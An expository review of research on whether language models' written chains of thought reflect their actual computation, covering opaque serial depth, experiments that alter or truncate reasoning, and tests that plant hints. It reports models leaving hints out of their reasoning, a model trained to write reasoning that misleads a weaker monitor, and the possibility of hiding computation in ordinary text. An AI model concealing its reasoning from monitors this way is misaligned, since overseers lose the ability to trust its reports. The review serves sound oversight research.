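*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) applies circuit depth to individual models to get numbers for real networks. It uses circuit depth instead of a layer count, which would be simpler, because the amount of work in a layer varies between architectures. The circuits operate on real numbers and have two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum. The other applies a piecewise analytic function (roughly, one that is smooth in pieces) to a single number. Each gate adds 1 to the depth.

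A network's depth is then the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of size polynomial in *S*, of the longest path in *C*

Here *S* is the number of parameters in the network. Without the limit on size, the definition would be useless, because a large enough shallow circuit could compute any function by looking up the output in a table of every possible input.

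Opaque serial depth is the largest serial depth of any stretch of computation between consecutive points treated as interpretable. For an ordinary chatbot, these points are the input tokens and every token the model writes. A model that writes 10,000 tokens therefore has large serial depth overall, but its opaque serial depth is only that of one forward pass.

The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (depth 1) and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero (depth 1), for a total of 2. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (depth 1), adds the four products in pairs (depth 2) and applies a ReLU (depth 1), for a total of 4. The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, for a total of 3. The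 network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The neurons in a layer compute in parallel, so widening a layer to a million neurons would add depth only through the extra rounds of pairwise addition in the next layer.

The same method gives these upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the sequence:

| Model | Formula | Bound at the longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
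| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, and doubling its input length adds 20 to that depth. These depths are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is generally intractable, so the true depths may be much lower.

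For other architectures, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how opaque serial depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the number of tokens *T* and the length *D* of the hidden-state vectors. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is of order *L*(log *T* + log *D*). A recurrent network passes a hidden state directly from each token to the next, so a path of computation can run along the whole sequence as well as up through the layers, and the depth is of order (*L* + *T*) log *D*. In a continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. If it does this *K* times and nobody can interpret the states, the depth is of order *KL*(log *T* + log *D*).

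These are far apart at plausible sizes. With 60 layers, 131,072 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the transformer comes to 60 × (17 + 12) = 1,740. The recurrent network comes to about 1.6 million, and a transformer with 1,000 continuous thoughts to about 1.7 million.

### Deciding what counts as interpretable

All of these figures depend on which points in the computation count as interpretable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of "interpretable". To judge a given point, they suggest testing whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point, or looking at what training optimized it for.

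*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, turns the second suggestion into a rule. A point counts as a bottleneck if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three main conditions. After its initial training, the model must have produced human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images. Its possible outputs there must not have expanded beyond that material since. And developers must not have modified the model to treat those outputs as a different type of data, such as an encoding of its own hidden states. Training therefore may not send gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights, back through the tokens as if they were ordinary hidden states.

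Redwood also changed the gates, allowing any function of two 32-bit values and capping the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, hidden states of *d* numbers and a sequence of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and a longest sequence of 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. Redwood's detailed count gives 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found for the same model. The network is the same in both cases; the gap comes from more permissive gates and a more tightly optimized circuit. A depth figure is useful for comparing models under one definition, but it isn't a count of reasoning steps.

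DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is a clearer example of the same thing. About 12,200 of its depth comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Redwood considers this a flaw in the definition because such a routine clearly can't do any dangerous reasoning.

An advantage of Redwood's rule is that developers can apply it before they train a model. Its drawback is that tokens still count as bottlenecks even if further training turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish. The rule therefore limits how much serial computation can happen between tokens that began as language, which is weaker than a limit on how much can happen between statements a reader understands.

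Google's DiffusionGemma shows how much the choice of rule can matter. It is a text diffusion model, which means that it doesn't write one token after another. It starts from a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds it passes on the current tokens, along with a list of numbers for each position that blends the tokens it considers likely there. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on. If the states between rounds are opaque, DiffusionGemma's depth is at most 608,016, against 21,235 for the ordinary model, or 28.6 times as much. If they are interpretable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, and in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.)

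Engels and colleagues tested which figure is fairer by limiting what passes between rounds. At each position they kept only the eight most likely tokens, or only tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and discarded the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the surviving tokens on 800 real user prompts. The tokens kept by the 3% threshold mostly matched the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were similar in meaning. Many of the extra tokens kept by the eight-token rule looked arbitrary, because the model had often already given its first choice a high probability.

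Redwood's rule still counts DiffusionGemma as deep, because the blended numbers never had a clear link to material humans can understand. For this model, the experiment seems to be better evidence than the rule. But the experiment can only be run after training, and Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or heavy training on outcomes alone, could make such numbers much harder to interpret.

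Even the favourable result covers only what the paper calls variable transparency, which means understanding snapshots of the computation. Algorithmic transparency, which means understanding how the model got from one snapshot to the next, is harder here because every token in the block can change in every round and later words can influence earlier ones. Someone could therefore read all the drafts and still not know why the model revised them.

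### Networks that can go deeper without writing

Besides diffusion, continuous thoughts are another way to get more depth between readable tokens. The best-known design that uses them is Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. Where an ordinary model would pick a token, Coconut feeds its final hidden state back into the first layer. This state can hold far more than one word, and training can directly adjust it to be useful to the next pass. By Redwood's count, 1,000 such thoughts would have 1,000 times the opaque depth of a single pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that these states might still be partly readable with the logit lens, which translates a hidden state into the tokens it most resembles.

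A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. Looping the whole stack *k* times multiplies the opaque depth by *k*. A modest number of loops changes little, because two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But developers can increase *k* much more easily than they can train a taller stack. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that if the number of loops grows even as slowly as log *n*, the network can probably solve problems outside TC⁰, which it can't do with the same number of written steps. Each loop passes on the full hidden states at every position, while a written step passes on one symbol.

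Whether a model with a fixed number of loops still has to write once the loops run out depends on how the network stores its intermediate states. Transformers keep a cache of numbers from earlier tokens for attention to look up, and in an ordinary network each layer looks up only what the same layer stored. Under the same scheme, a looped network would need a separate store for every loop. Geiping and colleagues, who built a looped model in 2025, proposed letting different loops share storage to save memory.

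Suppose a network runs eight loops per token but has only four storage slots, so the fifth loop overwrites what the first loop stored. The next token's first loop then reads the previous token's fifth-loop result from that slot. The result has reached an earlier stage of processing without passing through any text. The new token's fifth loop can build on it and store the outcome in the same slot, and this can repeat for each later token. The opaque depth therefore grows with the number of tokens, as *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* notes, even though each token still gets only eight loops. The model has to produce more tokens to gain more steps, but those tokens could be about anything.

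Korbak and colleagues described the chain of thought as the only route for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, which is true of a standard transformer but not of this design. Applying the argument to a commercial model therefore requires knowing its architecture, which developers often keep secret. This has become a point of dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### What the text has to contain

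The argument shows that a standard transformer can't work out the answer to a sufficiently serial task before writing the first step. It might have memorized the answer to a famous problem, or guessed it, but it can't reliably solve new problems of that kind without using the tokens it writes. On such tasks, the text, or something in it, is therefore a cause of the answer.

It is hard to know which tasks these are. People solve many problems one step at a time that a network can solve in parallel, as with the 1,024 numbers. A depth of several thousand operations may also be enough for a good deal of reasoning, and nobody knows how many gates an inference takes. Researchers can stop a model from writing out its reasoning and see whether it fails, but a failure is ambiguous. Redwood points out that the model may not have tried hard without its chain of thought, and that training it to try may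 teach it new abilities. Korbak and colleagues add that some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

The argument also doesn't establish what the tokens mean. If the words "left" and "right" were swapped throughout the imitation of a Turing machine and the weights adjusted to match, the network would compute the same answers from a text that misled every reader. Training on human writing keeps the words of actual models close to their usual meanings, an effect Korbak and colleagues call a natural language prior. How close they stay is an empirical matter, and further training can weaken the effect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in theory hide a computation in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor would detect it, and they expect that deliberate training could eventually produce this. They also cite tests in which models that needed their chain of thought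 to succeed mostly struggled to get past a monitor.

A model's written reasoning can omit most of the computation and still supply the intermediate results the model needs. Suppose a task takes 1,000 dependent steps and the network can do ten of them in one pass. It needs to write down an intermediate result about 100 times, and the other 900 results never have to appear. The written results don't describe the steps between them, just as "282" doesn't describe how a network multiplied 47 by 6. Anything that takes only a few steps can be left out of the text entirely. Leaning towards an answer that the user has hinted at requires hardly any serial computation, so a model could write out every step of a long derivation because it needs them, yet never mention the hint that determined its conclusion.

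## Experiments that cut, alter or replace the written reasoning

If a model uses its written steps to reach an answer, changing those steps should change the answer. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by keeping the question the same, cutting or altering the chain of thought, and having the model answer from the changed text. If the answer changes, it depends causally on the text. If it stays the same after every change, the model probably has another way of reaching it.

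### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran four tests of this kind on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question the model wrote 100 chains of thought, averaging about four sentences, and then chose an option.

In the truncation test, the researchers cut each chain of reasoning after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer after the first of four sentences as it does after all four, the last three probably made no difference to its choice.

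In the mistake test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to contain an error, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. When the inserted error changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

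The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the chain or inserted the error.

| Questions | Truncation | Mistakes | Accuracy without and with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic, from a civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
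| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59%, 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82%, 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88%, 90% |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The same model relied heavily on its text for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. But relying on the text didn't always improve accuracy, so a chain of thought can evidently cause an answer without being a good reason for it. On LogiQA the text often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy by about five.

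The paraphrase test checked whether a model was storing useful information in its punctuation or choice of words, where a human reader would miss it. Another model, which couldn't see the question, reworded the beginning of each chain of reasoning, and the original model continued from the new wording. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all tasks, so the exact phrasing probably contributed little to the benefit of the reasoning.

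Finally, the researchers replaced the whole chain with dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for that question. If the benefit came only from extra computation, dots should have helped too, but they didn't raise accuracy on any task. This is evidence against the extra-computation hypothesis for this model, but it isn't decisive. Nobody had trained the model to use dots, and it might still have used the extra forward passes when the tokens were words.

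### A measure that followed accuracy

As a shortcut for comparing models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues counted how often each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They took a high count as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

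Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated this comparison on three families of open models. They noticed that weak models often choose the same letter whatever the options are. A model that always picks "A" will pick it with and without written reasoning, and will look unfaithful for that reason alone. To correct for this, they divided one rate by another:

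corrected score = (share of answers that stay the same with written reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same when the options are shuffled)

After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score, up from 2.5%. Some of that link follows from arithmetic. A model that gets 96% of the questions right both with and without written reasoning must give the same answer both times to at least 92% of them. It would score as highly unfaithful on those questions however it used its text. Bentham and colleagues therefore caution against using this rate to assess faithfulness.

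The rate also can't test the extra-computation hypothesis, since a chain of thought adds forward passes as well as text.

Human labels of individual chains show a different pattern. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) compared automatic faithfulness metrics with human labels from FaithCoT-Bench. In the data they analysed, 69% of the chains labelled unfaithful led to wrong answers. A wrong answer identified unfaithful chains at least as well as any of the metrics did. Among chains with wrong answers, none of the metrics did detectably better than chance.

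So Bentham and colleagues' corrected score rises with accuracy, while the human labels cluster on errors. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the score describes a whole model on a whole task and each label describes a single answer, but it would be surprising if both were good measures of the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can assess only plausibility, so the labels may be no better than the score.

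### Dots in place of words

The failure of dots in 2023 left open whether transformers couldn't use them or had never learned to. To find out, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer from scratch. In their main task, the network receives a list of numbers and has to decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10.

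On lists of 12 numbers, the network was 66% accurate, close to guessing, when it answered immediately, and 100% accurate when a row of dots came before the answer. On a second task, which involved matching pairs, it was 78.7% accurate with nothing before the answer, 93.6% with dots and 95.1% with written steps, so the dots produced about nine-tenths of the improvement that written steps did.

Dots can help because each one gives the network another column of hidden states to compute in. One column can add the first and second numbers while another adds the first and third, and so on. In the next layer, each column checks whether some third number completes its pair. The column that produces the answer then only has to check whether any other column found a match.

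The network learned this method only from a mix of training examples, half with dots and half with written sums of pairs that didn't depend on one another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than it did without them. It also didn't learn to use the dots from examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, and most human reasoning looks more like those examples.

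For the extra-computation hypothesis, this means added computation can replace the text almost completely on problems that divide into independent parts, though it doesn't mean that ordinary models work this way. Dots can't help with a long series of dependent steps, because they let the model do more computation in parallel but don't add sequential steps.

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had two large open models solve systems of equations without written reasoning. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains were smaller on other tasks, such as recalling two facts and adding them, where DeepSeek V3 improved only from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question gave no benefit, as one would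 expect if the network works on the question while processing the filler.

They also copied the hidden states stored at the dots from one problem into a run on another. On the systems of equations, this changed the second problem's answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the first problem's answer. The dots were the same in both runs, so the change in answers must have come from the copied hidden states.

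Some of the gain from filler, however, doesn't come from work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 71.8% to 81.8% at multiplying four-digit numbers, while GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either of two tasks. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, the multiplication accuracy of Qwen3.5-397B fell from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model stopped following the answer format. In one experiment with another Qwen model, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from receiving any information about the question, so the gain there could not have come from work on the question at those tokens.

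Baherwani and colleagues also report that the gains from filler are much smaller than those from ordinary written reasoning. This is evidence against the idea that extra computation explains most of the benefit of written reasoning, although it may on a few tasks.

### The same plan in more words

Dots are unlike anything a model would normally write. Wang and Reid (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* by comparing pairs of chains that a model had written itself. They sampled many solutions to each question and picked pairs that followed the same plan, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. If extra forward passes were enough to help, the longer solutions should have been right more often.

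On a set of competition mathematics problems, 13 reasoning models' longer solutions were correct 0.5 percentage points less often than their shorter ones. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models were an exception, with longer solutions correct 1.9 points more often. Some models without reasoning training gained more from length on easier school problems. Where length helped, the successful longer solutions contained more checking, such as substituting a result back into the equation. Extra explanation and restatement made no difference.

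In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite solutions in a short and a long form with the same calculations, then hid every number. The long versions typically raised accuracy by one to four points, while filler of the same length produced none of that gain. Wang and Reid conclude that the content of the extra tokens matters more than their number, but that neither hypothesis explains all of the results. A well-written explanation seems to help a little even when it adds no new calculation.

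### Altering single steps

Researchers can test which steps of a chain matter by altering them one at a time. Many such tests can overstate the importance of the last steps, because the model can copy the final answer from them. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) demonstrated this with worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting errors into the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a small Qwen model by 76 points, mostly because the model copied the number in that line. When Garcia removed the line and left the reasoning in place, the same errors lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

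Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final line. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never recovered the right answer, while one with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. This test measures how models read a finished solution. When the models wrote their own solutions, they rarely settled on an answer early, so the written steps could still have affected it.

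*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports that shuffling the lines of finished chains of thought lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In its mathematics tests, only the numbers and symbols were indispensable, including the answer where the chain stated it. The same distinction applies here, since a model can find a result in shuffled lines but may have needed the right order to write them.

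Some written steps seem to contribute little to the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to identify steps that nine open models wrote after their answer had apparently settled. Replacing those steps with other text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. A single chain can therefore contain both steps that the answer depends on and steps written after it has settled.

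Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) ran the strictest test of single steps in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*. They gave small Qwen models lists of facts about invented names, so that no model could have memorized the answers. The model had to follow two to six links from one name to another and write down the name it reached at each step. For every step, the researchers prepared a false alternative and worked out in advance which final answer it would lead to. They counted a success only when the model gave that answer.

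They inserted the alternative either by editing the name in the text or by patching, which leaves the text alone and replaces the hidden states at the name with states from a run in which the model had written the alternative. In Qwen3-4B, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching did so in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for patching at random positions. Patching the original fact in the question, which should be about as effective as patching can be, produced the predicted answer in 83% of cases.

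On this task, the answer depended on specific information in most of the written steps. The predicted wrong answers are better evidence for the text hypothesis than a drop in accuracy would be. Almost any damage to a chain can make a model fail, but altering a step should lead to the predicted wrong answer only if the model uses that step.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret the gap between the two methods as a sign that text editing exaggerates how much models rely on their steps. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at 20 points for problems with two links and 7 points for those with six. But patching could also miss some reliance. They patched at the eighth layer, so the original name was still present in the layers below, where later tokens could pick it up. The true figure may lie between the two methods' estimates.

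The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps, with a patching score of 68.4% for two links and 29.7% for six. Lanham and colleagues found the reverse, that larger models relied less on their written reasoning. The difference probably comes from the questions. A larger model knows more school science and can often answer without reasoning, but that knowledge doesn't help with invented names. Two models are too few to show whether the pattern is general.

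### When tampering changes the process

The tests described so far assume that a model treats altered text as it would its own. Kang and colleagues found reason to doubt this when they studied how GPT-OSS-20B adds three-digit numbers.

The researchers looked closely at one step, the second of the three additions that the model writes out. After an ordinary edit to this step, the next number reflected the change in 21.1% of cases, below the average of 39.3% for all the steps they edited. They then recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one, on other, unaltered problems. When they forced the model to use these patterns on the altered problems, the figure rose to 73.3%. With patterns from altered problems it was 14.7%, so forcing a pattern on the model doesn't by itself explain the rise.

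The network probably detects a number that doesn't fit and uses another source, such as the original question. Without the error, it would have used the written number. This supports their caution that tampering can change how the network reaches its answer. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues swapped the hidden states for that step at different depths. The swap had the most effect between the fifth and nineteenth layers, which suggests that the network can adjust to a change made earlier.

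When the model could continue freely after an error, it openly corrected the mistake in 44 of 60 sampled continuations, usually after a word like "wait". In two it carried the error through to a wrong total. In six it invented extra steps that led back to the right total, and in eight it gave the right total without acknowledging the error.

The 44 open corrections are hard to interpret because the same words could come from two different processes. The model may have checked the step and found that 112 + 100 is not 812, which would make the text a working part of the computation. Or it may already have had the final total and corrected the step because it wouldn't lead there, which would make the text closer to a justification.

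These results come from one easy task that the model can often do without writing anything. Kang and colleagues saw similar but mostly weaker effects at a few other steps.

### Dependence without faithfulness

Suppose a model writes 47 × 36 = 1410 + 282 = 1692, and an experimenter changes 282 to 283 before the total appears. The model might correct the error by writing that 47 × 6 is 282, and still answer 1692. It may have read the text, checked it and computed the total from the corrected number, but the answer would seem independent of the text because it didn't change.

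Another model answers 1693, so it seems to have added the two numbers, as the text says. It could also have given this answer without using 1410, by working out internally that the answer is about 1690 and taking only the last digit from the text. Changing 282 to 292 would test this, because a model that took only the last digit from the text would not change its answer. In general, an experimenter can rule out only the alternatives that the chosen alterations would reveal.

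A model's answer sometimes depends on its written reasoning in ways that the words don't describe. Baherwani and colleagues trained a model to answer correctly while writing reasoning that would mislead a weaker model. It learned to state the correct answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong conclusion. The model used that word as a cue to return to its first answer, though a reader who believed the argument would have expected a different one.

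The dependence may not involve the meaning of the text. In another of their experiments, a model wrote reasoning about two questions in turn, and deleting the reasoning about the first lowered its accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing the deleted text with a single random token fully restored the accuracy.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained on school mathematics problems paired with written solutions to unrelated problems. The models answered 82% of new problems of the same kind correctly, although they never wrote a valid solution. The experiment shows that correct answers can regularly follow written steps that could not justify them, but it didn't measure how much the answers depended on those steps.

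The text is part of the computation only if the answer depends on it in the undisturbed run, and it is faithful only if the answer also depends on it in the way the words describe. Bentham and colleagues therefore treat tests of this kind as necessary but not sufficient. But Lanham and colleagues point out that a chain written after the answer was settled could still correctly describe how the model reached it.

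These experiments can't detect one kind of unfaithfulness, where something in the question influences the answer but doesn't appear in the written reasoning. They change the reasoning and keep the question fixed, so that influence is the same before and after the change.

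## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the reasoning mentions it

To find out whether written reasoning leaves out an influence, researchers can plant one themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought says that the hint played a part. The usual score is

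acknowledgement rate = (switches where the reasoning credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

If a hint makes a model switch its answer on 20 questions out of 100, and the reasoning attributes the answer to the hint in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%. The rate leaves out the other 80 questions because nothing suggests that the hint affected them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe one version, in which Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed reasons for that answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the chains of thought never mentioned the order of the options.

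When a model changes its answer after a hint, the hint may not be the cause, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that this happened on about 1% to 5% of questions, so they used hints that produced more changes than that. A current version of the test, in *CRoS* (2026), plants only wrong answers, and only on questions that the model gets right without a hint. The questions are also open-ended, because a model guessing among four letters will sometimes pick the hinted one by chance.

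### Six kinds of hint

Later studies build on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in April 2025. It tested the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. Four were fairly neutral: a Stanford professor favoured an option, the model had supposedly chosen it before, a visual pattern marked it, or invented metadata listed it as the answer. The other two were more suspicious: grading code that revealed the accepted answer, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system. Some hints were correct and some were wrong. The researchers inferred that a model had used a hint when its answer changed to the hinted option.

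On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. The chains that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The rates also tended to be lower on harder questions.

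Anthropic's researchers then tried to raise the rate by training. They thought that a model that had to rely on its chain of thought for difficult work might also start to mention hints there. They trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding correct final answers. The rate at first rose by a relative 63% on MMLU, the exam questions that Lanham and colleagues also used, and by 41% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

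In a final experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of the prompts, but in most of the test environments its reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not encourage the model to mention the hint.

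### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Chua and Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models, which also wrote out their steps before answering. To count, a chain had to indicate that the hint had changed the answer; repeating the hint was not enough. The table shows how often the models met that standard.

| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
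|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside an option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for an option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary counterpart of R1, acknowledged the professor's influence 7% of the time. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models almost never acknowledged its influence.

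Reasoning models write chains two to five times as long as ordinary models do, so they might just be mentioning everything in the prompt. *Inference-Time-Compute*, an earlier version of the study, checked for this by also counting cases where the text credited a hint that had not changed the answer. Reasoning models still did better on a score that combined this error with failures to mention a hint that had changed the answer. The ordinary Gemini and Qwen models wrote 10 to 15 sentences on average, which is enough room to mention a hint about a professor. Telling ordinary models to include all relevant factors made no significant difference.

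Training may explain part of the gap. Developers usually train ordinary chat models with a reward model, which scores the whole response according to human preferences. The reward model has no information about what the answer would have been without the hint, so it may score an honest mention of the hint as confusion. Chua and Evans had no access to the developers' reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score responses instead, and it gave higher scores to those that left out the hint. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct answers, regardless of the steps, so it put less pressure on the model to write a tidy argument. That fits Anthropic's result, in which rewarding correct answers at first increased how often the reasoning mentioned the hint, but then stopped increasing it.

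### The same hints on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave Anthropic's six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning credited the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on model size, and two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

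DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young lists several possible causes, including more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how much the definition can matter by having different judges score the same transcripts. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

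| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 82.6% | 69.7% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, the first method accepted 883 chains that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only 2 that the first method rejected. The reasoning usually mentioned the professor, but often without treating the opinion as a reason. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under one method and seventh under the other. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared, and the rise from 39% to 74.8% doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 became more open about hints.

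Young compared the typical length of reasoning across models and found no consistent link with their scores. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, which came from comparing the lengths of chains that mentioned the hint with those that didn't.

Many users see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because models normally give short answers without explaining how they reached them.

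Models may also be more likely to mention a hint when it is wrong. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the chain can include that conflict. A helpful hint may agree with the working, and a model that gets a question right on the second attempt may have solved it without the hint.

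### Biases that nobody planted

These experiments all insert something unusual into the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unmentioned influences in plain questions by asking each one in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. A model that answers yes to both, or no to both, must be wrong about one of them.

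One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat. In the example given, its stated reasoning was that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time its stated reasoning was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

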